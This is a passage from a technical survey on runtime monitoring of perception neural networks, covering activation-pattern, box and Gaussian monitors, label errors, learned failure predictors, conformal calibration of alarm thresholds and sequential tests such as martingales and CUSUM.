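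Tighter shapes do not seem worth the extra time. Octagons, which add diagonal limits for each pair of neurons, took 121 seconds, yet boxes in four layers detected more unfamiliar digits with fewer false alarms. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (Wu, Falcone and Bensalem, 2021) also uses boxes, chosen after a preliminary study of more complex shapes.

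Boxes depend on the most extreme training values, so one unusual image can enlarge them. *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2021) instead computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ for each class and neuron over the training images. It counts a value as normal if it lies between μ − 2σ and μ + 2σ, a range that contains about 95% of the values if they follow a Gaussian distribution.

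Hashemi and colleagues' monitor counts the neurons that are in range and raises an alarm if there are too few. Requiring every neuron to be in range would reject most familiar images. If each of 40 independent neurons is in range for 95% of familiar images, all 40 are in range for only 0.95⁴⁰, or 13%, of them. An alarm at six or more out-of-range neurons would reject only 1.4%. Real neurons are not independent, so a team has to set the threshold on held-out data.

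At similar false-alarm rates, the Gaussian monitor mostly matched or beat the box monitor at detecting unfamiliar classes, and it did clearly better on CIFAR-10. This is surprising, because the Gaussian monitor treats each neuron separately and so misses unusual combinations of values, which the Mahalanobis distance can detect. The neurons' values were only roughly Gaussian. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan object to assuming that distribution without checking, and suggest Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution with a finite variance. It guarantees only that at least 75% of values lie within two standard deviations of the mean. Guaranteeing 95% takes about 4.5 standard deviations, compared with about two for a Gaussian, so the ranges are more than twice as wide and the monitor is less sensitive.

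### Tolerating small changes in the input

A slight change in lighting can push a neuron from just below zero to just above it. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, 2020) found that such changes caused too many false alarms on a model race track. Enlarging the sets with validation data did not solve the problem.

Cheng's remedy records every value a neuron could take if the input changed slightly. For each training image, the method assumes the values at an earlier layer, or the pixels, may each shift by up to Δ. It then calculates a lower limit l and an upper limit u for each monitored neuron. If l is above zero, the neuron is always on and the monitor records 1. If u is zero or less, the monitor records 0. Otherwise it records "either", and the set accepts both values.

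Suppose a neuron computes 2a − b from the inputs a = 0.5 and b = 0.8. Its value is 0.2, so an ordinary monitor records it as on. If each input can shift by 0.1, the value can be anywhere from −0.1 to 0.5, and the robust monitor records "either". A binary decision diagram stores "either" efficiently by leaving out the check for that neuron. For a box monitor, the method extends the box to include both limits.

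An alarm guarantees that no recorded training image is within Δ of the new input in every value at the chosen layer, so a small enough change to a training image can never cause an alarm. The guarantee doesn't cover a new image that differs from all the training images by more than Δ, as new images usually do when Δ applies to pixels.

In the race-track test, a network produced waypoints for steering from camera images. The best ordinary monitor raised false alarms on 0.62% of images and the robust version on 0.125%. At ten images a second, that is one false alarm about every 16 seconds for the ordinary monitor and every 80 seconds for the robust one. The robust version detected darkness, a construction site and ice on the track about as often as the ordinary one. However, some monitors that raised no false alarms also rarely raised correct ones. A large Δ could produce such a monitor, because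 it marks many neurons as "either" and the sets then accept almost any pattern.

Cheng also allows more than one bit per neuron. Two bits distinguish four ranges of values, coded 00, 01, 10 and 11 from lowest to highest, which combines the detail of boxes with the flexibility of patterns. Hamming distance is then no longer a sensible measure of similarity, because the neighbouring ranges 01 and 10 differ in two bits, while 00 and 10, which are further apart, differ in only one.

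### Choosing neurons and layers

For image classifiers, late layers work best. In the Gaussian experiments on MNIST, monitoring the fifth of eight layers detected 44.6% of unfamiliar digits, compared with 69.2% for the sixth and 73.5% for the eighth. Monitoring the last four layers together, with an alarm if any one of them looked abnormal, detected 80.0%, but the share of alarms that were false rose from 6.4% with the eighth layer alone to 9.8%. Henzinger and colleagues also found that extra layers mainly added correct alarms, but only when the network was trained on few classes. With many classes, the last hidden layer was enough.

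Neurons can be selected for consistency as well as for large weights. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a 2022 method that keeps only neurons whose values before the ReLU are always positive, or always negative, for a given class. For the class "car", this selection excludes neurons that are active for some ordinary cars and inactive for others, and so carry little information about whether an object is a car. At runtime, the method counts how many of the selected neurons do not have the expected sign.

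*TERMon* (2026) reduces the data much further, so that the monitor fits into simple hardware. It tracks eight numbers, three of which come from the network's inner layers: the average activation and the share of neurons that are off in an early layer, and the largest activation in a later one. The other five describe the input and the output. These numbers can't show which neurons are on. For example, the patterns 0011 and 1100 have the same share of neurons off, even if one is typical of cars and the other has never occurred.

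### From one label to a whole street scene

A street image can contain dozens of objects, so there is no single predicted class whose set the monitor could use. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, adapted the Gaussian monitor to PolyYolo, a detector trained on Cityscapes. They considered separate ranges for each class but instead computed one range per neuron from 500 training images. A pedestrian affects only a few neurons, and different ones depending on where the pedestrian stands, so the ranges for "pedestrian" would mostly describe the surrounding street.

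The monitor counts the neurons outside their ranges and compares this count with those for 100 other Cityscapes images. It raises an alarm if the new image's count would be in roughly the highest 5%. The table gives the results for the layer just before the output, with 100 images in each test.

| Images | Alarms |
|---|---|
| Unaltered Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.02 | 7 |
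| Gaussian noise, variance 0.04 | 91 |
| Gaussian noise, variance 0.06 | 100 |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.02 | 65 |
| Adversarial attack, strength 0.04 | 92 |
| KITTI, street images from another German city | 100 |
| A2D2, street images from Audi | 100 |

Most of these results are excellent for OOD detection but less convincing for a monitor meant to catch errors. Even the weakest noise made PolyYolo miss many objects, though it still found large ones, and the monitor accepted 93 of the 100 images with that noise. Yet it rejected every image from KITTI and A2D2, which show ordinary traffic recorded with other equipment. If PolyYolo still finds the cars in those images, the rejections are false alarms. Guérin and colleagues describe this mismatch between OOD detection and error detection.

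A monitor can check each detected object separately, so that the rest of the scene doesn't mask a small object. Dario and colleagues do this in their runway experiment, with a box monitor that examines the values behind each detected rectangle. This method doesn't check objects the detector missed.

### Learning which patterns accompany errors

*Prophecy* (2025) extracts rules from a network's activations for both correct and incorrect outputs, because a set of familiar patterns doesn't show which unfamiliar ones go with errors. At runtime, it counts how many rules of each kind an input satisfies across the layers. It labels the output "correct" or "incorrect" according to which count is higher, or "uncertain" if they are equal.

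This approach needs examples of errors, and a well-trained network makes few on its training data. The MNIST network of Cheng and colleagues was 99.34% accurate on the training images, which leaves about 400 errors out of 60,000 images. None of these errors would be caused by objects missing from the training data.

Errors are easier to collect for object detectors, which often miss objects. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns*, Yatbaz and colleagues (2023) trained a monitor on processed activations from a camera-based detector, because raw activations can be misleading. On Berkeley Deep Drive, a set of driving images, this reduced the share of missed errors by 14%.

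Their method sets the weakest activations to zero, which has little effect in lidar-based detectors because lidar returns are sparse and far fewer than 1% of the last layer's activations are non-zero already. In *Run-time Monitoring of 3D Object Detection in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and colleagues (2024) therefore used earlier layers, which keep more spatial detail. They trained an 18-layer image classifier to predict missed objects from the activations. Earlier layers gave better predictions but required more computation.

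*TRIM* replaces the full activation maps with five statistics for each channel: the mean, standard deviation, maximum, and 5th and 95th percentiles. It uses them to detect frames in which a lidar detector misses a road user in a corridor extending 50 metres ahead. Comparing these statistics with those of the nearest error-free training frames gave an AUROC of 0.617. Training on labelled misses gave 0.704 for the best version, which used two early layers and four consecutive frames. The last of the three layers tested was the weakest on its own, at 0.637, and adding it to the other two worsened the result. Detector confidence scored 0.436, which is worse than guessing. Frames with a missed object tend to contain more objects overall, which raises the top confidence.

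These figures are still too low for a monitor used on its own. To catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the best version also raised false alarms on 76% of the frames without one. The test set had 918 frames with a miss and 5,101 without, which gives about 870 real alarms and 3,870 false ones. Only 18% of the alarms would be real, compared with 15% if alarms were raised at random. *TRIM* recommends using the monitor as one signal among several.

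### Is a pattern monitor easier to certify?

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that a pattern monitor is relatively easy to certify. Each set contains every pattern recorded for its class, so an alarm proves that no correctly labelled training image of that class had the new pattern. The argument is sound for this narrow claim, because an assessor can verify it from the code and the training images without assuming anything about how the neurons' values are distributed. A statistical detector offers only a probability, which may no longer hold when the road differs from the test data.

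However, a safety case needs evidence that the monitor catches wrong outputs, and whether a pattern is familiar does not establish whether the output is right. On MNIST with γ = 2, 41 of every 60 alarms were on correct labels, and 84% of the errors caused no alarm. A monitor that accepted every possible pattern would fully meet the guarantee but catch no errors, because it would never raise an alarm.

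Henzinger and colleagues prove that if the boxes have converged, meaning that no further input from a known class would enlarge them, then any input that raises an alarm does not belong to the predicted class. But a team can't establish from a finite training set that its boxes have converged. Henzinger and colleagues simulated convergence by adding the test images of the known classes to the boxes, which removes false alarms on those images by construction. Even when the boxes have converged, an unfamiliar object can fall inside one and raise no alarm.

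Assessors would also struggle to relate the rules to hazards. Dario and colleagues call rules about neuron values opaque and uninformative for system safety. An aviation engineer can judge whether a limit of 4 degrees to either side of the runway makes sense, but not whether neuron 17 should be on when neuron 23 is off. A team still has to test the monitor on labelled data to find out how many errors it catches, and the result is a statistical estimate with the same weakness that Cheng and colleagues see in other detectors. In 2023, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan wrote that the field still lacked a rigorous way to design and validate such monitors.

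The guarantee is more useful in combination with formal verification, which proves properties of a network mathematically. Proving something about all possible images is usually infeasible, because images have too many pixels and networks too many layers. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan describe a 2020 method that starts from a box monitor at layer k and analyses only the layers after it. Engineers try to prove that

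f_L( … f_{k+1}(v) ) is not in S_risk, for every v in the box

where S_risk is a set of dangerous outputs. If the proof succeeds, the network cannot produce a dangerous output for any image that the monitor accepts, whether or not the image resembles the training data. For the race-track network, engineers might prove that no accepted image leads to a waypoint more than two metres to the left. They could not prove in this way that a label is correct, because that depends on what is actually in front of the camera, and a scooter can have the same feature vector as a car.

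## Catching confident errors on inputs that resemble the training data

Networks also make mistakes on ordinary images, such as confidently labeling a pedestrian in clear daylight as a vehicle. Such an image is outside the model scope, but it resembles the training data, so even a perfect OOD detector would accept it. Distance scores are especially weak here because they measure how far an input is from the training data.

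### The zero-distance argument

The basic distance score is u(x) = min d(x, x′) over all training inputs x′. If x is itself a training input, the minimum includes the distance from x to itself, so

u(x) = 0 for every training input x

In *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, Rueß (2022) notes a problem with using distance as a measure of uncertainty. The formula contains neither the network's output nor the true answer, so the score can be zero whether or not the network is right.

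The problem extends to inputs near each training input. The score u(x) of an input x is at most its distance d(x, t) to any training input t, so a monitor with threshold τ accepts everything within τ of t. The network's logits are continuous, so if a wrong class clearly has the highest logit at t, it also has the highest logit at all inputs close enough to t. As long as the true answer stays the same, there is a small region around t where the network is wrong and the monitor raises no alarm.

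Suppose the network labels a training image of a pedestrian as "vehicle", and the camera later records a similar pedestrian at a distance of 0.1. The score is at most 0.1, so a monitor with a threshold of 0.5 accepts the label. A threshold below 0.1 might catch the error, but it would also reject most correctly labelled objects if they often score up to 0.4.

A training image is guaranteed a score of zero only when the score is the distance to the nearest neighbour. With the distance to the 50th-nearest neighbour or the Mahalanobis distance, an unusual training image can get a high score. But these scores also don't depend on whether the network's prediction is correct, so an error in a crowded part of feature space still gets a low score.

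### What causes these errors

Sometimes the network never learns to fit a particular training example. Training is a heuristic search for a low average loss, and Rueß and Burton note that the network may still give wrong answers on its own training data.

In other cases the network fits mislabelled examples. If annotators labelled some cyclists as pedestrians, the network may learn to do the same.

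Classes can also overlap. From the front, a distant cyclist can look just like a pedestrian. If 70% of the images that look like this show pedestrians, the best possible answer is "pedestrian", and it is wrong 30% of the time no matter how much data the team collects.

A network may also rely on an incidental cue. If nearly all the pedestrians in the training set are on pavements, the network may treat the pavement as evidence for "pedestrian" and mislabel a person standing in the road.

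Finally, an attacker may cause errors deliberately. They could plant training examples that pair a small visual mark with a wrong label, so that the network later outputs that label whenever the mark appears. Adversarial attacks instead alter the input images at runtime.

The table shows what one would expect from each kind of score, given how it works.

| Cause | Distance to nearest training input | Ensemble uncertainty | Activation pattern |
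|---|---|---|---|
| Training example never fitted | Zero | Often high, but low if all members make the same error | Alarm, unless the pattern also occurs in the predicted class |
| Wrong label, fitted | Zero | Low if all members fitted the label | No alarm, because the pattern is in the wrong class's set |
| Overlapping classes | Low | High, mostly aleatoric | Usually no alarm, because both classes contain such patterns |
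| Incidental cue | Low if the features mainly encode the cue | Low if all members use the cue | Usually no alarm |
| Planted examples | Low | Low, because members share the training data | Usually no alarm |
| Perturbed input | Low in pixels, possibly high in features | High if the change fools only some members | Alarm in some cases |

Ensembles are most useful when classes overlap and each member divides its probability between the same classes. But a single calibrated network can represent the same uncertainty, and Gillis and Trappenberg cite a 2021 finding that the advantage of ensembles shrinks once the individual networks are properly calibrated. Errors caused by an incidental cue are harder for an ensemble to detect, because networks trained on the same images are likely to learn the same cue.

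### Leaving misclassified images out of the monitor

The ResNet-34 image classifier that Guérin and colleagues used misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images (0.25%). A nearest-neighbour monitor that stored all 50,000 would give each of these 127 a score of zero. The obvious remedy is to build the monitor only from images that the network classified correctly, as the original pattern monitor does.

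Guérin and colleagues tested this remedy with a simple version of the box monitor that draws one box per class. Across their 54 test cases, leaving out the misclassified images raised the average recall of errors from 0.75 to 0.77, a consistent gain (p = 2.6 × 10⁻⁹). For every 1,000 errors, the monitor would catch about 20 more and still miss 230. Precision fell by a small but consistent amount and still rounded to 0.68.

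A few misclassified images can make a difference because they are unusual. When Guérin and colleagues projected the feature vectors onto two dimensions, these images were clear outliers that made the boxes much larger. Leaving them out adds no computation at runtime, so a team might as well do it. However, every test case mixed in-distribution images with OOD ones, so the averages don't show how much leaving out the misclassified images helps with in-distribution errors.

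Comparing an input's features with those of the training images can't help much if errors and correct outputs have similar features. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) built a nearest-neighbour monitor using only images in which a detector had found every person, then tested it on new photographs from the same collection, COCO. The monitor's AUROC for predicting whether the detector would miss someone was 0.543, barely better than guessing. Two other scores that compare features with those of the training images reached 0.533 and 0.525.

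### Auditing the labels

Leaving out misclassified images when building a monitor does not remove mislabeled images whose wrong labels the network has fitted, because the network's output matches the label and so counts as correct. Such an image's feature vector can enlarge the wrong class's box, and its activation pattern enters the wrong class's set. If the test labels contain the same mistake, the network's error also counts as a success in testing.

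*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees et al., 2026) measured how common such labelling mistakes are by relabelling four widely used datasets, with at least 11 people judging the class of each object. It found 1,026 objects with the wrong class in KITTI (2.6% of the original labels) and 85 in Cityscapes (0.1%).

Missing labels were far more common. KITTI lacked labels for 22,710 objects, equal to 57% of the number it did label. This count includes many tiny objects and objects in areas that the original annotators deliberately ignored. It falls to 961, or 2.4% of the number labeled, when limited to objects that were at least 40 pixels high and whose class the annotators largely agreed on. A missing label can train a detector to miss a real pedestrian, and a monitor built from the same labels would treat that miss as correct.

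Relabelling everything is expensive, so some teams use software to flag suspicious labels for people to review. *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them* (2025) trains such software on deliberately corrupted labels, and it outperformed earlier methods on both simulated and real errors. Penquitt (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, combined automatic flagging with crowdsourced review of the pedestrian labels in KITTI and found that about 18% of the original labels were missing or inaccurate. The review corrected hundreds of errors with little effort, but even the best flagging methods missed up to 66% of the label errors.

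The 2026 study also found that methods that worked well on simulated mistakes performed poorly on real ones. Expert reviewers found that the study's own KITTI labels still lacked 11.6% of the visible objects, compared with 41.5% for the original labels. Wrong labels that the network has learned to fit are probably among the hardest to flag automatically, because the network's output agrees with them.

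### Comparing distances between classes

A distance score can also take labels into account. Chouragui, Cohen and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Estimation based on Geometric Separation*, compare how close an input is to the predicted class and to all other classes. With the sign reversed so that higher means less trustworthy, their simpler score is

u(x) = ( D_same(x) − D_other(x) ) / 2

where D_same is the distance to the nearest training input of the class that the network predicts for x, and D_other is the distance to the nearest training input of any other class. A positive score means that the most similar training example contradicts the network.

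This fixes the zero-distance problem for examples the network never fitted. For the training image of a pedestrian that the network labels "vehicle", D_other is 0 because the image itself is in the pedestrian class. If the nearest vehicle is at a distance of 0.6, the score is 0.3, and a threshold of 0 rejects the output. The fix works only if the team sorts the training images by their human labels. If the team sorts them by the network's outputs, the image counts as a vehicle, D_same is 0, and the monitor accepts the error again.

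For a correct-looking output, the size of the score has a geometric meaning. If u(x) is −1, every input within a distance of 1 from x is also closer to the predicted class than to any other. The largest radius for which this holds, using Euclidean distance, is

min over x″ of max over x′ of ( d(x, x″)² − d(x, x′)² ) / ( 2 d(x′, x″) )

where x′ ranges over the training inputs of the predicted class and x″ over all others. On a line, let x be at 0, the only x′ at 1 and the only x″ at 3. Points below 2 are closer to x′, so the largest radius is 2, and the formula gives (9 − 1) / (2 × 2) = 2. The simpler score gives a radius of 1, which is valid but smaller. It needs only two nearest-neighbour searches, whereas the exact radius requires comparing many pairs of training inputs.

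*A Geometric Method for Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Real-time* (Chouraqui, Cohen and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the method, converts the score to a probability with a curve fitted to held-out images. For a neural network on CIFAR-10, the expected calibration error was 1.27%, compared with 5.16% for temperature scaling. On German traffic signs, it was 0.40%, compared with 1.11%. The simpler score did about as well as the exact one.

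Good calibration doesn't show that a monitor can find errors. If a network is right 90% of the time, a monitor that gives every output a 90% chance of being correct has no calibration error but can't tell right outputs from wrong ones. The tests also compared small images of uniform size by pixel distance, which is a poor guide for street scenes. The method must store the training set, and on a laptop it made between 7 and 47 estimates a second and was slowest on CIFAR-10.

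In street scenes, it would be better to measure distance between feature vectors, but comparing those from the last hidden layer may add little. The network computes its label from the same features, so the nearest training images will often belong to the predicted class even when the prediction is wrong. The method also fails when the network has fitted mislabeled or planted training examples, because the most similar training example then supports the wrong answer. When classes overlap, the two distances are nearly equal, so the score is close to zero, which is a useful warning.

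### Training a predictor on the network's own failures

A team can collect examples of a network's errors and train a second network to recognise them, without assuming that errors look unusual. Keser and Knoll (2026), in *LFA*, did this for missed road users in camera images. They trained a detector, froze it and ran it on held-out images. They counted an image as an error if at least one labelled object had no predicted box of the same class with an intersection over union of at least 0.5. They then trained a small network to predict these errors from the detector's features at four layers.

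Zimmermann and colleagues also used features from DINO, a large vision network pretrained without labels. Their monitor converts the detector's features and DINO's into two lists of 64 numbers each and measures the angle between them. Training makes the angle small for images in which the detector found every person and large for the rest.

The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether an image or lidar frame contains a missed object. The rows use different data and different definitions of a miss, so only comparisons within a row are fair.

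| Study | Detector and data | Confidence | Nearest neighbours | Learned predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keser and Knoll | DETR, KITTI | 0.854 | – | 0.912 |
| Keser and Knoll | Faster R-CNN, KITTI | 0.735 | – | 0.842 |
| Keser and Knoll | DETR, Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.798 | – | 0.805 |
| Keser and Knoll | Faster R-CNN, Berkeley Deep Drive | 0.701 | – | 0.716 |
| Zimmermann and colleagues | YOLOv8, people in COCO | – | 0.543 | 0.929 |
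| *TRIM* | CenterPoint, lidar | 0.436 | 0.617 | 0.704 |

The learned predictors did best in every row and beat nearest neighbours by a wide margin on COCO. Their lead over the confidence baseline nearly disappeared on Berkeley Deep Drive, which is larger and more varied than KITTI. Keser and Knoll's confidence baseline is a predictor trained on the detector's confidence scores, whereas *TRIM* used the highest raw score. This may explain part of the difference between the two papers' confidence results, and suggests that labelled failures are valuable even for a monitor that uses only the detector's output.

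In the COCO test, the detector found 64.3% of the people in all images and 84.5% of those in the images that the monitor accepted. The monitor raised the figure only by rejecting images in which the detector had missed people, and the fallback would then have to handle those images. Zimmermann and colleagues set the threshold to reject 5% of the images in which the detector had found everyone, so the total share of rejected images was higher than 5%.

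Most of this gain came from combining the two sets of features and training on labelled failures. An ordinary classifier trained on the same features and labels reached 83.7%, almost as high as the angle. A classifier trained on the DINO features alone reached only 69.1%.

The gap between learned predictors and distance scores narrowed on unfamiliar images. Zimmermann and colleagues tested drawings, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather without adjusting the threshold. Their predictor's average AUROC fell to 0.803, while that of nearest neighbours rose to 0.689. On sketches, the detector found 34.1% of the people in images accepted by a score based on unusual features, and 29.5% of those in images accepted by the learned predictor. There is therefore a good case for using both kinds of monitor, the learned predictor for known failures and the other for unfamiliar inputs.

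Learned failure predictors depend heavily on where their training examples of failures come from. Zimmermann and colleagues collected theirs from images the detector had trained on, where it probably makes fewer mistakes than in operation, and perhaps different ones. Keser and Knoll avoided this by using held-out images, but their results still depend on KITTI's incomplete labels. They attribute some apparent false alarms to missing labels, including one on an image with distant vehicles that no annotator had marked. But the detector had found those vehicles, so the missing labels alone don't prove that the alarm was justified.

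A predictor can't learn to recognise an error that the labels count as correct. It is also a neural network, so it can make confident mistakes too. Running DINO on every image adds considerable delay, and an alarm for the whole image doesn't show where a missed person is.

### Checking against physical constraints and other sensors

Unlike all of these remedies, physical constraints don't depend on the training data or its labels, so they can reveal errors that the training data caused. Rueß suggests using background knowledge and physical laws to check whether a network's output is plausible. Guérin and colleagues mention a 2018 method by Kang and colleagues that sets constraints on the shape of predicted boxes.

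Such a rule could catch the scooter that the network labels "car" with 93.6% confidence. Suppose the bottom edge of its box puts it 50 metres away, as in the earlier example of a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A box 14 pixels wide then corresponds to a width of 14 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.7 metres. A car seen from behind is about 1.8 metres wide, so a rule could require cars to be at least 1.4 metres wide, which would reject this label. The rule would reject it even if every scooter in the training set were labelled "car".

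Motion provides another check. If a "pedestrian" moves two metres between images taken a tenth of a second apart, the implied speed is 72 kilometres an hour, so either the label or the position is wrong. An object that vanishes from the middle of an open road between two images is also suspicious.

These rules catch only implausible outputs. Pedestrians and slow cyclists have similar widths and speeds, so mistaking one for the other may break no rule. A scooter crossing the road looks longer and may pass as a car, while a car half hidden behind a van may look too narrow to be one. The distance estimate can also be wrong on a hill.

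A second sensor, such as a lidar, can help catch objects the camera network misses, although *TRIM* notes that adding sensors purely for monitoring isn't always worth the cost. The benefit also depends on whether the two sensors fail independently. If the camera network misses 2% of pedestrians and the lidar misses 5%, both would miss only 0.1% if their failures were independent. They could both miss as many as 2% if they struggle with the same pedestrians, for example in thick fog or because both detectors learned from the same incomplete labels.

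## Setting the alarm threshold and using several frames

Because the monitor's scores for right and wrong outputs overlap on real data, every threshold trades missed errors against false alarms. To choose one, a team runs the network and the monitor on labelled images and counts the errors caught and the false alarms at each candidate threshold. These images must be new to both the monitor and the network. A nearest-neighbour score is zero for every image the monitor has stored, so a threshold based on stored images would reject almost everything on the road. Suppose the network gets 100 of 10,000 held-out images wrong, and the counts are as follows.

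| Threshold | Errors caught | False-alarm rate | False alarms | Alarms that are real | False alarms a minute, at 30 frames a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5% | 495 | 16% | 89 |
| Middle | 80 | 1% | 99 | 45% | 18 |
| High | 50 | 0.1% | 10 | 83% | 2 |

Moving from the low threshold to the middle one avoids 396 false alarms but misses 15 more errors. This is worthwhile only if a missed error is less than about 26 times as harmful as a false alarm.

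Automatic rules for choosing a threshold also involve a judgement about how bad missed errors are compared with false alarms. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a rule that maximises the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. F1 is 0.28, 0.57 and 0.63 from top to bottom in the table, so this rule would pick the last threshold, which misses half of the errors. The paper also offers a second threshold with guaranteed recall, because a missed event is often worse than a false alarm in safety-critical monitoring.

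### Why most alarms can be false

The low threshold looks good on paper, since it catches 95% of errors and rejects only 5% of correct outputs. Yet only 95 of its 590 alarms, or 16%, are real. With e as the network's error rate, r as the share of errors caught and f as the false-alarm rate,

share of alarms that are real = e·r / ( e·r + (1 − e)·f )

Correct outputs outnumber errors by 99 to 1, so if the monitor flags even a small share of them, false alarms outnumber real ones. Improving the network increases the proportion of false alarms. If the network erred on only 0.1% of images, only 2% of the same monitor's alarms would be real.

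A camera running at 30 frames a second produces 1,800 images a minute, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per frame means about 18 false alarms a minute. A monitor that evaluates each frame separately needs a rate of about 1 in 108,000 to average one false alarm an hour.

*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats frequent nuisance alarms as a defect in the monitor, because operators eventually ignore them. An automatic fallback would keep responding to every alarm, but a car that brakes 18 times a minute is unusable.

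### Conformal p-values

Conformal methods turn any score into a number with a known false-alarm rate. The team sets aside a calibration set of n images that played no part in training the network or building the score, and stores their scores. For a new image, let k be the number of calibration scores at least as high as the new one. The p-value is

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

If 4 of 999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new score, p is 5/1,000, or 0.005. The monitor raises an alarm if p is at most a chosen level α. With 999 scores and α = 0.01, this makes the tenth-highest calibration score the threshold.

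The guarantee requires the calibration scores and the new score to be exchangeable, meaning that they are equally likely to arrive in any order. The new score then has the same chance of taking any of the 1,000 ranks, so it lands in the top ten at most 1% of the time. This holds regardless of the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, point out that the +1 makes the guarantee exact for small samples and keeps p above zero. The +1 also means that p can't fall below 0.01 with only 99 calibration scores, so a monitor with α = 0.001 would never raise an alarm.

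The calibration set determines what counts as a false alarm. If it contains only outputs the network got right, the guarantee limits alarms on correct outputs. If it contains all familiar images, the guarantee limits alarms on familiar images, including those the network gets wrong.

The 1% false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) warn in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this average is of little use to a team with only one set. With 999 independent scores and α = 0.01, the actual false-alarm rate falls between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of calibration sets. With 99,999 scores, the range narrows to between 0.94% and 1.06%. Bates and colleagues also construct stricter p-values whose guarantee holds for the team's own calibration set with a chosen probability, but these detect fewer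 outliers.

### What the guarantee leaves out

Conformal calibration on normal data limits false alarms but not missed errors. A monitor that used random numbers as scores would meet the 1% false-alarm guarantee and catch 1% of the errors. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) states that calibration bounds its own detector's false alarms, but only experiments can show whether the detector finds failures.

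A team can limit the miss rate by calibrating on errors instead. With 99 recorded errors, a threshold at the fifth-lowest of their scores would miss at most 5% of new errors on average. This holds only if the new errors are exchangeable with the recorded ones, so a threshold calibrated on mislabelled pedestrians carries no such guarantee for a scooter.

The guarantee also stops holding when conditions change. If the calibration images come from clear days, the false-alarm rate in fog could be 1% or 60%. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) lists hardware wear, sensor drift and changes in operator behaviour as further causes, and recommends recalibrating in long deployments. An OOD monitor therefore loses its guarantee in the conditions it is meant to detect. A burst of alarms in fog is still a useful warning, but its p-values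 no longer measure how often the monitor rejects correct outputs.

### Prediction sets and enlarged bounding boxes

Conformal prediction uses the same calibration step, but it changes the network's output instead of raising an alarm. In *Predictive inference for time series*, Barber and Pananjady (2025) define the prediction set as every possible answer whose score is no higher than a quantile of the calibration scores. For a classifier, the score of a label can be one minus its softmax share. If the quantile is 0.97, the set contains every label with a share of at least 3%. For the scooter, the set is {car, pedestrian}, with shares of 93.6% and 4.7%.

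With α = 0.05, such sets contain the true label at least 95% of the time on exchangeable data. The scooter's set can't contain the true label, because "scooter" isn't on the list. For bounding boxes, the equivalent is a safety margin. If the true bottom edge lies within 8 pixels of the predicted one for about 95% of held-out objects, the system extends each box downwards by 8 pixels.

Sets and margins help with planning, since a vehicle can keep clear of the whole enlarged box. They don't show whether a particular output is wrong. A monitor could raise an alarm whenever a set holds more than one label, but the 95% figure is how often the sets contain the true label, not how often the alarms are correct. Margins also don't help when the detector misses a pedestrian, because there is no box to enlarge.

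### Waiting for several frames

A real problem usually lasts longer than one frame, so a monitor can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence. The simplest rule raises an alarm only when several frames in a row exceed the threshold. If each normal frame has an independent 5% chance of exceeding it, the chance that three in a row all do is 0.05³, or about 0.01%.

Video frames are not independent. Suppose a shadow or a wet patch pushes one normal frame over the threshold, and each following frame then has an 80% chance of exceeding it too. The probability of three normal frames in a row exceeding it is then 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 3.2%, 256 times as high as if the frames were independent. Waiting for three frames hardly helps, because the second and third mostly repeat the first.

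The rule also misses real errors. If the score has an independent 80% chance of exceeding the threshold on each frame with an error, it exceeds the threshold on all three frames of a given run only 51% of the time. Requiring three of the last five frames instead raises the chance of an alarm to 94%. On independent normal frames, this change raises the false-alarm probability to 0.12%, still far below the 5% for a single frame.

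### Martingales and the CUSUM update

Counting treats a score just above the threshold like one far above it. A martingale test uses the p-values themselves, and works like a gambler who bets that they will be small. Starting from 1, the monitor multiplies its total at each frame by a factor such as

0.5 / √p

The factor is 5 for p = 0.01, 1 for p = 0.25 and 0.5 for p = 1. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, as it should be for normal data, the factor averages exactly 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average. If the p-values are also independent, the total has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, however long the test runs, by Ville's inequality. Three frames in a row with p = 0.01 raise the total from 1 to 125.

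A long normal period weakens the test, because the total typically shrinks by about 18% a frame. After 1,000 normal frames it is around 10⁻⁸⁴, and raising it to 100 takes about 123 frames with p = 0.01. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) prove in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that the delay of the standard test can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method starts a new bet at every frame and combines the results, so its delay grows only with the logarithm of that time. In one simulation it detected the change about 350 times faster than the standard test.

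The cumulative sum procedure, or CUSUM, is an older way to forget the past. It adds up evidence and never lets the sum fall below zero:

S_t = max( 0, S_{t−1} + g_t − δ )

where g_t is the evidence from frame t, such as the logarithm of the betting factor, and δ is an allowance that keeps the sum near zero on normal data. The monitor raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold τ, and then usually resets the sum to zero.

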